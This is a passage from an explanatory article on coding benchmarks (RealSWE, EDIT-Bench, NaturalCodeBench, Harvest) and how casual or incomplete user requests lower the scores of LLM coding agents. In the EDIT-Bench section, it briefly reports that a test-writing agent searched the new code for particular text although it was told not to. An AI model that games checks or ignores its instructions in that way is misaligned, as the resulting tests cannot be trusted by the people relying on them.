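The other proposed mechanism explains why altered prompts sometimes produce better code. Models are trained on many programming problems, and a familiar phrase may trigger a memorised method that doesn't fit the task. Without the phrase, the model may use a more general method that works.

Akli and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a road trip. Several cities are joined by roads, with only one route between any two of them, and the program must find the shortest trip that visits every city, starting and finishing anywhere. In the problem's sample, the roads have a total length of 9, the longest path between two cities is 7, and the longest single road is 4.

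A traveller who returned to the starting city would cover every road twice, for a total of 2 × 9 = 18. Without the return, the trip can be shorter by the length of the longest path, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. Three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one central city fit these numbers. The shortest trip starts at the far end of the 3-road and goes to the centre (3), out and back along the 2-road (4), and then along the 4-road (4), for a total of 11.

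With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path, and got 18 − 4 = 14. When the prompt left out one line, which limited the length of a road to a billion, the model wrote a program that searched for the longest path, and it passed.

The deleted line was useless for the task. A note in the sample warned about overflow, which happens when a number is too big for the space reserved for it, but Python's whole numbers grow as needed. Akli and colleagues think the limit and the warning together pushed the model towards the wrong shortcut. They give a similar explanation for a problem on exchanging currencies. When "currency" was changed to "resource", the model stopped working backwards through the exchanges and found the right answer.

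Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed before a line was deleted from the description. In 21 of them, the deleted line seemed to have led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and in 19 it seemed to have suggested the wrong method. In another nine, the model had apparently failed because it made a mistake while trying to write an especially fast program.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. If that sensitivity were the only cause, gains and losses on hard problems would be about equal, which is roughly what the table shows for LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues respond that several models improved on the same problems, but chance alone would produce a similar overlap. With vaguer words, at least two models newly solved 69 of the 1,055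 problems. The ten models had 411 such gains in total, which, if scattered at random, would put two or more on roughly 60 problems. For deleted requirements, the study found 27 such problems, and chance would give about 30. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that particular phrases misled them, and the researchers call for controlled experiments.

Even if the mechanism is real, it gives people little reason to write vaguer requests. Nobody knows in advance which phrase will mislead a model, and on HumanEval the losses were far larger than the gains. The faulty road-trip program also gave the wrong answer for a sample in its own prompt, so a coding agent that ran the program on that sample might have corrected it.

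### Ten programs with the same wrong answer

If more than one program would satisfy a request, a model might write different ones when asked repeatedly. Several research groups have built tools on this idea that have a model write a number of programs for the same request, run them all on the same inputs and compare the results. If the results differ, the tool treats the request as unclear and asks the user a question.

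Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this idea in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs per task. The prompts were the originals from MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

The programs varied more on average when the prompt was unclear. But on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically. On 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the alteration, all ten were wrong in the same way. With the original MBPP prompts, this happened on 10% to 16% of tasks.

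One of the original prompts asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes text, whole numbers and decimals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time. The tests accept only the largest whole number, but nothing in the description suggests that. Most programmers would probably have read the prompt as the model did, so one could fairly blame the benchmark.

The LiveCodeBench figures are harder to interpret. The models were wrong in the same way on 18% to 32% of the original problems, and making the prompts less complete hardly changed this. Contest problems are difficult, and ten programs can share a bug or a bad method even if the model understood the question, so only some of these cases can be misreadings.

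Richter and Papadakis then simulated a conversation. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs and asked a question only if the programs disagreed. A second model, which had the intended solution, answered the question. On the ambiguous MBPP prompts, the pass rate rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% on the original prompts. On 23% of these tasks, all the programs agreed on a wrong answer, so the model never asked a question. The same happened on 50% of the tasks with contradictory prompts.

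On the original MBPP prompts, writing 25 programs instead of ten only reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unanimous wrong answers from 11.1% to 8.5%. A tool would need about 300 matching programs for each request to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 further programs would behave differently. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

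The earlier calculation about 100 tasks assumed that an agent guesses an unstated choice correctly half the time. If a model instead reads each request the same way every time, its average score could be the same, but running it again would seldom help. The person who wanted the header row would get an empty file each time, with no sign that the request could be read another way.

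## RealSWE: the same repository task in benchmark wording and in user wording

RealSWE, published in August 2026 by Kim and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University, compares benchmark wording with user wording on whole software projects. Unlike in small exercises, a model can look in the project for facts missing from the description. The study takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and uses several versions of each description. The project, reference solution and hidden tests stay the same, so any difference in score between versions must come from the description or from chance.

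Tests built directly from real sessions can't isolate the effect of wording in this way. If agents did worse on requests from SWE-chat than on GitHub issues, the cause might be messier projects or harder tasks.

### The parts of a request

Kim and colleagues sort the information in a request into categories based on GitHub's standard issue forms. A bug report can have five parts, and the invented issue about the empty table has four of them:

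- The problem statement is what goes wrong. Here the export crashes with an error in line 88.
- The desired behaviour is what should happen instead, which is a CSV file with only the header row.
- The reproduction steps are the actions that lead to the crash.
- The environment information is the software version and the operating system.
- Additional information is anything else, such as a link, a date or the name of the person who reported the bug. The invented issue has none.

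A feature request has only three parts: the feature, the motivation and additional information. For example, "Add an export to PDF" is a feature, and "the CSV file loses the colours" is a motivation. Desired behaviour is not a separate part, because a request for a feature already describes what the program should do.

The four dimensions of style are formality, sentence type, certainty and use of the first person. The request "Export dies on an empty table, fix" is casual and certain, contains a command and does not use the first person.

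### What people leave out of a first message

GPT-5.4 applied these categories to 718 opening requests from SWE-chat and to 1,229 task descriptions, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 729 from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the share of descriptions that contain each part.

| Kind of task | Part | Real user requests | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem statement | 99.8% | 100% |
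| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Reproduction steps | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment information | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature request | Requested feature | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature request | Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature request | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% consist of a problem statement, alone or with some additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark prompts. (For a feature request, the problem statement is the requested feature.) Almost two thirds of the real requests contain only the problem statement, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark prompts.

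Part of this contrast comes from the requirement lists in SWE-Bench Pro, which Kim and colleagues merged with the issue text before labelling it. The benchmark column therefore describes the text the benchmark gives an agent, which is more than the person who reported the problem wrote.

People may also leave out the desired behaviour because it seems obvious. Someone who reports that a server crashes on empty input doesn't need to add that it shouldn't crash. Whether the server should return an error or an empty result may be less obvious, but the person may not have thought about it or may not care.

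The real requests also differ from the benchmark prompts in style. Among the real requests, 87% are casual and 51% consist mainly of commands, while 94% of the benchmark prompts are formal and about 89% consist mainly of statements. The two groups don't differ consistently in certainty or use of the first person.

Two people checked samples of the labels and found 93% of the information-category labels in SWE-chat fully appropriate. Formality was harder to judge, and they agreed on 82% of the real requests, with a kappa of only 0.48. The exact share of casual requests is therefore uncertain, but the difference from the benchmarks is far too large for labelling errors to explain.

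### Average length hides a lot

The real requests average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE) range from 1,672 to 2,776. The average real request is therefore about 15% shorter than the average prompt in the benchmark with the shortest prompts, and about half as long as in the one with the longest. Kim and colleagues describe real requests as "far shorter" than GitHub issues, but these averages don't differ that much.

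These are means, and the study gives no medians for length. A few very long requests can raise the mean well above the median. If nine requests have 300 characters each and a tenth has 11,570 because someone pasted in a log, the mean is 1,427 and the median is 300. The sizes of RealSWE's reference solutions are similarly skewed, with a mean of 134 edited lines and a median of 62.

Pasted text counts towards the length of a request. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes a test task at the coding tool company Cursor that consists of a pasted stack trace and the word "fix". A request like that can be longer than a carefully written issue, although the person typed only one word. It has just one of the five parts, because the sorting rules count error messages as part of the problem statement.

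### How the 381 task families came about

A task family is one programming task with several descriptions. GPT-5.4 first classified each benchmark task as a bug fix or a feature request, then removed the headings that GitHub's forms had inserted. Issue writers sometimes put text under the wrong heading, and when the headings were left in, the model sorted the text by heading instead of by content.

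Next the model assigned every line of the description to exactly one category, without rewriting anything. This preserves the original information, but it means a task can't enter RealSWE unless its description has every part. Only 302 tasks met this condition. Another 101 bug fixes were missing just the environment information, so Kim and colleagues copied it from the container, the prepared computer environment in which the agent works, and also added it to the original description.

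GPT-5.4 then reworded the parts of these 403 tasks in the most common style from SWE-chat, which is casual and certain, uses commands and avoids the first person. It had to leave code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers could now build a description from any combination of parts.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the sorting and the rewording on a three-point scale. The researchers dropped the 22 tasks that got the lowest grade on any criterion, all because of bad sorting. That left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

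Two people checked samples of 100 tasks at each stage. They found that 95% of GPT-5.4's bug-fix or feature labels were correct. In the sorting sample, they considered five of the 372 filled categories badly sorted, and the grading model gave four of these the lowest grade. For rewording, the grading model and the people agreed 99% of the time, but a grader that always gave full marks would also have agreed almost every time, because nearly all the rewordings were good. The model gave full marks to the one rewording that the people found to be missing information.

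The two checkers also compared descriptions before and after rewording, without knowing which was which. In 82% of their judgments the reworded one was more casual, and in 97% it was closer to a command. They didn't compare the reworded descriptions with requests from SWE-chat, so it is unknown whether a reader could tell them from real requests.

Some of the results read like something a programmer would type, such as "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command" for Django, a Python tool for building websites. Others are less convincing. The prompt for a bug fix in Matplotlib, which draws charts, starts with a plausible command but ends with "attn @ericpre", a note to get a GitHub user's attention. The model kept the note because it was in the issue, but few people would type it to an agent.

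The selected tasks aren't easier than the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, resolved 53.9% of them with the original descriptions, compared with 63.0% of the excluded tasks, and their reference solutions are longer on average. But their descriptions are unusually complete, because RealSWE includes only tasks with complete descriptions. About a quarter of the benchmark bug fixes don't state the desired behaviour, so cutting descriptions down to the problem statement would probably lower the resolve rate less across the whole of the two benchmarks than it does in RealSWE.

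### Seven models with shorter descriptions

For the main test, Kim and colleagues chose one user-like version of each task so that the mix matched the proportions in SWE-chat. About three quarters contain only the problem statement, and the rest also have additional information. Seven models attempted every task three times in its original version and three times in its user-like version. All used the same simple agent program, which can only run shell commands, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

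| Model | Original | User-like | Change, all tasks | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
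| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model resolved fewer tasks with the user wording. The resolve rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, or about 24 of the 381 tasks. It fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. Because the rates with the benchmark wording were only around 50%, each model lost between a tenth and a sixth of the tasks it would otherwise have resolved.

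The agents hardly worked longer on the shorter descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly less work, while the others took 1.8% more steps and cost 6.2% more on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 42.6 steps per task to 44.2. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents searched the project for the missing information but didn't find enough. But one or two extra steps allow very little searching, and an agent that doesn't notice anything is missing has no reason to search. Richter and Papadakis saw something similar in small exercises, where a model often wrote the same wrong program ten times with no sign of uncertainty.

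MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place with the original descriptions to second with the user-like ones, going from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 points ahead. It also cost 6.5 cents per task, against 16.1 for Qwen, so a buyer who relied on the original ranking might have paid more than twice as much for no benefit.

The fall in scores is much better established than the new ranking. A lead of 0.5 points is about two tasks, and repeated runs of the same model often differed by more than that. Kim and colleagues tested the change in the gap between these two models using a stricter measure, which counts a task as resolved only if at least two of the three attempts succeed. The gap moved by 3.7 points in MiMo's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3 and a *p* value of 0.040. But seven models make 21 pairs, so chance would produce about one result like that.

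### Removing one part at a time

The user-like versions differ from the originals in both style and information. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues ran a longer experiment with the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. They first reworded the descriptions without removing any information, then removed one part after another. The rates below are averages over the four models.

| Kind of task | Description | Resolution rate |
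|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Original text | 56.3% |
| Bug fix | Reworded, all five parts | 56.3% |
| Bug fix | Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Bug fix | Environment information also removed | 55.1% |
| Bug fix | Reproduction steps also removed | 54.4% |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% |
| Feature request | Original text | 44.2% |
| Feature request | Reworded, all three parts | 42.4% |
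| Feature request | Additional information removed | 43.0% |
| Feature request | Motivation also removed | 39.6% |

For bug fixes, rewording alone made an average difference of 0.0 points, with the four models ranging from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 0.9. A casual command with all the facts worked as well as the issue it came from. Similarly, when Lucchetti and colleagues swapped words in the student prompts, most of the changes did little harm.

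For features, rewording lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, and three of the four models did worse. None of the eight comparisons, one per model and kind of task, was statistically significant. The total fall for features in this experiment was 4.5 points, so if the 1.8 points are real, style accounts for two fifths of it. The study's 189 tasks are too few to rule that out. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the confidence interval for the effect of rewording was from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

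Removing the desired behaviour had by far the largest effect, lowering the rate by 8.0 points on average. This was about four fifths of the total fall for bug fixes, and the loss was significant for each of the four models. To check that the order of removal didn't matter, the researchers also added the desired behaviour to five combinations of the other parts, using the two DeepSeek models. This raised the rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time, and seven of the ten comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

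Removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the evidence for this effect is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8, too little to distinguish from chance. Kim and colleagues count motivation among the valuable parts because the confidence interval for the average, from 0.2 to 8.2 points, just excludes zero. Their separate significance test gave a *p* value of 0.076, which would normally count as inconclusive.

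Reproduction steps and environment information added nothing measurable, although most developers in the survey by Zimmermann and colleagues found steps to reproduce a bug helpful. A likely reason is that an agent can get much of this information itself. It can run the program, and it usually still has the error message, which is part of the problem statement. In roughly half of the bug fixes, the environment information had come from the agent's own container, so the agent could look it up.

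That may not carry over to ordinary use. If a person sees a bug on Windows while the agent works on a Linux server, the operating system could be the most important fact in the request. The study would also have missed small effects. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, removing the reproduction steps led to an estimated loss of 1.0 point, with an interval from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 3.8.

Users requesting a bug fix can improve their request by saying what should happen instead. On bug fixes, a problem statement with the desired behaviour did 3.8 to 6.1 points better than one with additional information, depending on the model. In the invented case, describing the desired behaviour takes six words, "should just write the header row".

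### Weak agents or requirements nobody could guess

Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overestimate how well agents do on real requests. But the hidden tests didn't change when the descriptions got shorter, so they still check for the behaviour the developers chose. On some of the lost tasks, an agent may have written sensible code for the request it received.

In the invented case, an agent that writes an empty file is at fault if the project's code showed that the header was needed. If nothing in the code favoured either choice, the agent has only guessed differently from the developers. RealSWE counts both as failures, so the 8.0 points mix the two kinds, and the study doesn't show in what proportions.

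Unstated requirements may well make up a good part of it. Each SWE-Bench Pro task has a list of requirements that the tests will check. In sorting these lists, Kim and colleagues would have classed a line such as "an empty table must produce a file with a header" as the desired behaviour of a bug fix, which the user-like versions leave out. Those versions therefore lack much of the text that made the test fair.

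A feature request has no separate category for desired behaviour, so the same kind of line would have counted as part of the requested feature, which every version keeps. This may be one reason why scores on features fell by only 3.7 points. Kim and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the description of a feature already includes how the program should behave. But if the text includes a list written for a benchmark, the user-like feature requests contain more than people would type. Such a list would also help explain why the user-like prompts average 1,417 characters when several of the published examples are only a sentence or two long.

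In both versions, the agents also received SWE-Bench Pro's interface details, such as the names of functions that the tests call, whenever a task had them. Users rarely supply these details, so for such tasks a real request might lower the score by more than RealSWE found.

The losses across models also fit missing requirements as the cause. If the agents failed mainly because they were bad at working out what the user wanted, the stronger ones would be expected to lose less, but DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 15% of its original score and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%. If some tasks can be guessed correctly only by luck, every agent would lose a similar fraction. For example, if 30% of the bug fixes an agent can resolve depend on an unstated choice and it guesses right half the time, it would lose 15% of its successes. That is about the loss measured when the desired behaviour was missing (8.0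 points out of 54.4), but the example is only an illustration, since a lower share of such tasks with worse guessing would give the same result. The comparison across models is also weak evidence because it covers only seven, all from the middle of the field.

Missing details don't excuse every failure, however. Agents kept about 85% of their successes on bug fixes when the prompt didn't state the desired behaviour, so the problem statement and the code are usually enough. The agents took few extra steps, so more searching might have found some of the missing details.

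Leaving out the desired behaviour may hurt real users less than the experiment suggests, because they are more likely to omit it when there is only one sensible outcome. The experiment removes it from every task, including those where the outcome is in doubt. Every bug fix in RealSWE started with a description that stated the desired behaviour. Issue forms ask for this even when it's obvious, but SWE-Bench Pro has requirement lists because the issue alone wasn't enough.

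Faulty tests also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Datacurve, which publishes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro's tests and reports 25% false negatives, meaning correct code that the tests rejected. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates an error rate of 5–10% for that benchmark, which was checked more carefully. A test that rejects correct code however the task is described lowers both scores equally, so it can't explain a drop between them. But a test that accepts only one of several reasonable results will reject more reasonable solutions when the description no longer specifies which result is expected.

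In *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026), Jain describes this as a general problem with public benchmarks. Most developer requests allow many valid solutions, so a benchmark with fixed tests either penalises some of those solutions or adds requirements that no user wrote. RealSWE's two versions of a task roughly match these options. The original SWE-Bench Pro text includes the added requirements, and when a bug fix is given in the short version, the tests penalise reasonable alternatives.

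Jain also points out that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified from memory. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to be told the desired behaviour, which would make the fall in RealSWE smaller than it would be on new code. The fall could instead be larger if a model recalls the fix only when it reads the original words of the issue, but this effect can't be large for bug fixes, since rewording the complete descriptions caused no fall there.

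Two additions to the experiment would have separated failures caused by weak agents from failures caused by unstated requirements. People could read a sample of the code that failed only with the short version and judge whether it does what the request asks. Developers who don't know the project's history could attempt the short versions, which would show how many are solvable at all. Either result would be better evidence about real use than the resolution rate, but both checks need many hours of skilled work, while the hidden tests run automatically.

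### Other limits

Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and they name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as omissions. The best model they ran resolved little more than half of the original tasks. A stronger agent might find more of the missing facts in the code. It would also have fewer ordinary programming failures, so unstated choices would cause a larger share of its remaining failures. Its overall loss could be larger or smaller than 6.4 points.

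RealSWE covers only the first message of a session, and its agents can't ask questions. Later messages in SWE-chat often supply what the first left out, so the 5.4% figure for bug-fix requests that state the desired behaviour understates how many people eventually state it. Agents in SWE-chat can also ask questions, and Baumann and colleagues found that they stopped to do so in 6.8% of turns that began with a request to write, restructure or connect code. A question such as "empty file or header only?" would settle the invented case, and Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools should ask for the desired behaviour before they start.

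The user-like prompts are also imitations, and rather uniform ones. Only about half of the real requests consist mainly of commands, but the model aimed for commands throughout. It also had to preserve the meaning and the technical terms, so the prompts keep the exact names from the original issues, such as "SpanSelector" in the Matplotlib task. Somebody using a charting program might write that dragging across the plot messes up the scale, and an agent would first have to find out which code that refers to. RealSWE measures how much missing parts and a casual tone hurt performance, but it hardly tests vague wording, because the people who wrote the original issues knew the technical terms.

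## EDIT-Bench and Harvest: tests built from requests that people typed

A model wrote the user-like prompts in RealSWE to imitate real requests. Other researchers build benchmarks from verbatim prompts, which are real requests that nobody has rewritten. Users didn't type these requests with tests in mind, so the researchers have to find or write tests afterwards, and most of the requests are dropped in the process.

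### The argument for real requests

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) objected in *NaturalCodeBench* that HumanEval, MBPP and similar benchmarks mostly contain well-defined exercises in algorithms, basic programming or data science. People at work ask for other things, such as a program that reads an XML file and extracts certain fields. Zhang's team accepted that such requests are difficult and expensive to test, but thought a benchmark needs them to reflect what users experience.

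Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *EDIT-Bench* that a request for an edit may make sense only together with the file the developer has open and the lines they have selected. The team wanted a benchmark that was easier to apply to new models than rating sites, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Those sites use real requests but need a great many new votes for every new model, whereas anyone can rerun a fixed set of requests with tests.

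Researchers at Meta, who published Harvest in 2026, wanted to choose a model for the company's engineers. Comparing models on live users takes weeks and may give some users a worse assistant. Public benchmarks are quicker, but their programming languages, prompts and projects differ from Meta's. Models may also have seen public tasks and their solutions in training, while Meta's code is private. Harvest draws on real sessions, as does Cursor's CursorBench.

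A real request has its own kind of task, programming language and project as well as its own wording, and any of these can change a model's score. NaturalCodeBench, the forerunner of the later benchmarks, shows how hard it is to separate their effects.

### NaturalCodeBench

The queries came from users of CodeGeeX, an online coding assistant, who had agreed to research use. GPT-3.5 discarded every query that didn't ask for a task, that allowed more than one correct output for an input, or that involved randomness or uncertainty. People then reviewed the rest by the same rules. More than 80% of the queries failed, and 402 remained, half in Python and half in Java. GPT-4 drafted a solution and tests for each, and programmers corrected both.

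The prompts differ somewhat from what users typed. Most users wrote in Chinese, so the researchers translated the queries and tested each one in both languages. They also showed the model one sample test, because the tests call functions by names that the users never specified.

The problems average 78 words, compared with 23 for HumanEval by the same count. The HumanEval average of 68 words given earlier probably includes the worked examples. The real requests that passed the filter were longer on average than the hand-written exercises.

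GPT-4 did best of the 39 models on NaturalCodeBench, passing about 53%. Llama 3 70B and a version of GPT-4 Turbo both scored 81.7% on HumanEval, but 37.1% and 51.5% on NaturalCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had tuned their models too closely to HumanEval-style problems or neglected practical coding. They may be right, but the comparison can't show whether users' wording affected the scores, because half the NaturalCodeBench problems are in Java and many involve images, PDFs or other files that HumanEval never uses.

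### From 2,672 accepted edits to 109 problems

EDIT-Bench covers a narrower activity, in which a developer selects code in an editor and types an instruction, and a model rewrites the code. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) estimates that such requests make up about 19% of conversations with coding assistants.

Chi and colleagues wrote a free extension for the code editor VS Code. It showed users edits from two models and recorded which edit, if any, they accepted. It also saved the instruction, the file, the highlighted code and the cursor position, unless the user's privacy settings prevented this. The 458 users received free access to the models but no payment.

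| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Edits that a user accepted | 2,672 |
| Python and JavaScript only | just over 1,700 |
| Without near-duplicates, trivial edits and purely stylistic edits | about 470 |
| With working tests | 109 |
| With translations into four other languages | 540 |

Trivial edits include adding one parameter, and stylistic edits include adding a comment. Near-duplicates arose because users sometimes tried similar prompts on the same code to compare the models.

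Five experienced programmers then wrote the tests. They saw everything the extension had saved, and were told to follow the user's intent and accept different ways of carrying it out. They dropped requests that were still too ambiguous. A second programmer reviewed each set of tests. About 28% of the Python candidates got tests, but only 9 of the 100 JavaScript ones did, probably because JavaScript projects are harder to set up and often draw web pages, which are hard to check automatically.

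The researchers had first tried to have a coding agent write the tests. The agent often searched the new code for particular text, even though it was told not to. When a fully automatic pipeline wrote the tests, every model scored 0%, so the tests must have been broken or far too strict. Chi and colleagues suspect the agent couldn't work out what the users wanted.

Translation adds no new tasks. Of the original problems, 85 were in English, 15 in Russian, 4 in Spanish, 3 in Chinese and 1 in Polish, and GPT-4o translated each into the other four languages. Four fifths of the 540 prompts are therefore translations that no user typed. The counts by language add up to 108 problems, one fewer than the 109 in the table. The conference version by Chi, Chen and colleagues (2026) has 545 prompts, which is five times 109.

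### Longer instructions that specify less

The instructions in EDIT-Bench average 238 characters, compared with 140 in CanItEdit and 100 in EditEval, two editing benchmarks whose instructions people wrote for the test. The real instructions in EDIT-Bench also vary much more in length, with a standard deviation of 738 characters, against 105 and 49 for the other two. As with the requests in SWE-chat, a few very long instructions, probably pasted error messages, must be pulling the average up.

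The instructions also differ in what they contain:

| Kind of edit | Real instruction | Instruction written for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | "add example usage" | add a method with a given name that averages the locations of the five most similar houses |
| Changed feature | "do not use R style, use python style" | let quiz users skip questions, with given names for the new method and the counter |
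| Bug fix | a pasted error message about mismatched array shapes | make a named function return the right result, with the formula |
| Faster code | "optimize the computation by better batching the latter part" | speed up a named algorithm by avoiding one kind of calculation |

The benchmark writers name the function and usually describe the result, while the developers refer to things on the screen, such as "the latter part", and rely on the highlighted code to explain them. Benchmark writers can be brief too. CanItEdit has both a detailed and a minimal instruction for every problem, but programmers made up the problems for the benchmark.

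One EDIT-Bench instruction is the single word "remove". The user hadn't highlighted any code, so the tool could only add code, and the file contained faulty functions for removing parts of a graph. Chi and colleagues infer that the user wanted these functions written properly. Without this context, the instruction could also be a request to delete a class or a function.

The programmers who wrote the tests could see the position of the cursor, but the main experiments did not give it to the models, because models did no better with it.

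### What makes an edit hard

Chi and colleagues called a problem hard if 20 or fewer of their 40 models solved it, which split the set roughly in half. Instructions for hard problems were nearly five times shorter than usual, and the highlighted code was slightly longer. They argue that a model can't rely on a short instruction alone and has to combine several pieces of information.

This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that missing information lowers scores, but the evidence is weaker because nobody shortened the instructions on purpose. A few pasted error logs among the easy problems could also explain part of the gap.

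In the highlighting experiment, seven models attempted the problems with the code file alone and then with the highlighted section marked. Marking it raised the scores of five models by 0.4 to 3.5 points and lowered those of the other two by 2.6 and 3.7. The average gain was 0.7 points, or about four of the 540 problems, although Chi and colleagues call highlighted code crucial. Adding the cursor position helped some models and hurt others, with GLM-4.6 falling from 56.5% to 44.8%.

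The models may have needed the highlighting less than expected because they always received the whole file. A model can often guess from the instruction and the file which part the user means.

### Faulty tests for real requests

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined the 15 problems that none of the 40 models solved, and found that the benchmark was at fault in 11 of them. One test expects the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 2 to add up to 5 instead of 7, so seven of the 12 strongest models failed it by giving the right answer. In another problem, the tests need a file that the set-up never copies into place. The tests for a third problem reject a standard way of logging errors in Python because the code doesn't contain one particular string.

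So at least 10% of the 108 problems are impossible or unfair, even though two people worked on each set of tests. There may be more, since the audit looked for these faults only in problems that every model had failed. These 11 problems make up about a fifth of the "hard" half, so short instructions are at most part of why it is hard.

Other tests are too lenient. The typical problem has four tests, and 14 problems have only one. The evaluation prompt tells the model to leave everything outside the highlighted section unchanged, but many tests don't check whether it did. In one problem, the tests only count the layers of a certain type in a neural network, so a model could alter the other layers and still pass.

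The instructions are authentic, but the sample also over-represents a few users and one field, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Thirty-one of the 108 problems share their code with at least one other problem, and 11 come from the same program for loading a set of photos, probably one person's project. Almost 90% of the problems are in Python. Machine learning accounts for 36% of them, compared with 7% of requests in Copilot Arena, an earlier project that logged developers' code completions.

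### Old scores and weak correlations

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score in the 2025 paper, 64.8%, and was the only model above 60%. It was still first in January 2026 on the leaderboard that Chi, Chen and Shar (2025) maintain, which then listed 44 models. All the models on the leaderboard are now more than a year old, so it is little help in choosing a model today.

Some newer models scored below older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.8%, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5 scored 49.3%, four points below the much older GPT-4o. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5 made mistakes with indentation and unusual inputs. The tests could also be partly responsible. The programmers who wrote them had looked at example solutions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the tests may favor the way those model families write code, though nobody has checked this.

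Chi and colleagues also compared their scores with three other rankings. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, 0.32 with SWE-bench, and 0.11 with Chatbot Arena, a rating site. They take these low correlations as a sign that real edits test something the other benchmarks miss.

Noise could produce the same result, because chance differences in scores weaken the correlation between two rankings even if both benchmarks measure the same skill. The first two comparisons cover only 17 models each, so a coefficient below about 0.48 is indistinguishable from zero. For Chatbot Arena, the paper gives a *p* value of 0.01, which doesn't fit a coefficient of 0.11 over 30 models. A score near 50% on 108 problems also has a standard error of almost 5 points, and translating the problems does little to reduce it. Eighteen of the 44 models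 on the leaderboard are within 7 points of each other, so much of their order may be due to chance.

### How Harvest finds its tests

Meta's researchers didn't write tests for Harvest. Their automatic pipeline, REAP, looks for tests that already exist in the company's code. It starts from tens of thousands of code changes that engineers made with a coding assistant and then merged, meaning that they added them to the shared code. It uses only sessions with a single prompt, and processes them in four steps:

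1. A model sorts each prompt into one of 17 task types. Some types, such as bug fixes, count as testable, while others, such as changes to documentation or to the look of a screen, do not.
2. The pipeline checks whether it can undo the merged change in the current code. It has to use the current code because Meta's build tools change constantly, and old versions soon stop working.
3. It collects tests that might cover the change, and an agent judges whether each one really concerns the changed code.
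4. It runs the remaining tests several times without the change and with it, and keeps those that reliably fail without it and pass with it.

The agent under test then gets the engineer's exact prompt and the code without the change.

The repeated runs matter because tests in a large system sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a timeout. A test that fails once by chance without the change and then passes with it appears to check the change, but it will also pass when an agent has done nothing, which inflates the scores.

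Running every candidate test several times would be too expensive, so the team first used a single run to filter them. This removed some usable tests, and the process produced 108 tasks. When the agent instead judged relevance first and the team repeatedly ran only the relevant tests, 132 tasks remained, including some in languages the first method had missed.

Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic judgments. The sorting of prompts matched the answer they agreed on in 87 of 100 cases, about as often as the two had agreed with each other before discussion. The judgments of whether a test was relevant to a change matched in 43 of 50 cases, but the researchers had initially agreed with each other on only 70% of these, so even experts find this hard.

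The median change has 39 lines in two files, and a typical task has only one test that fails without the change and passes with it. If that test checks a detail the prompt doesn't mention, an agent can do everything the prompt asks and still fail.

### Prompts that point to the code

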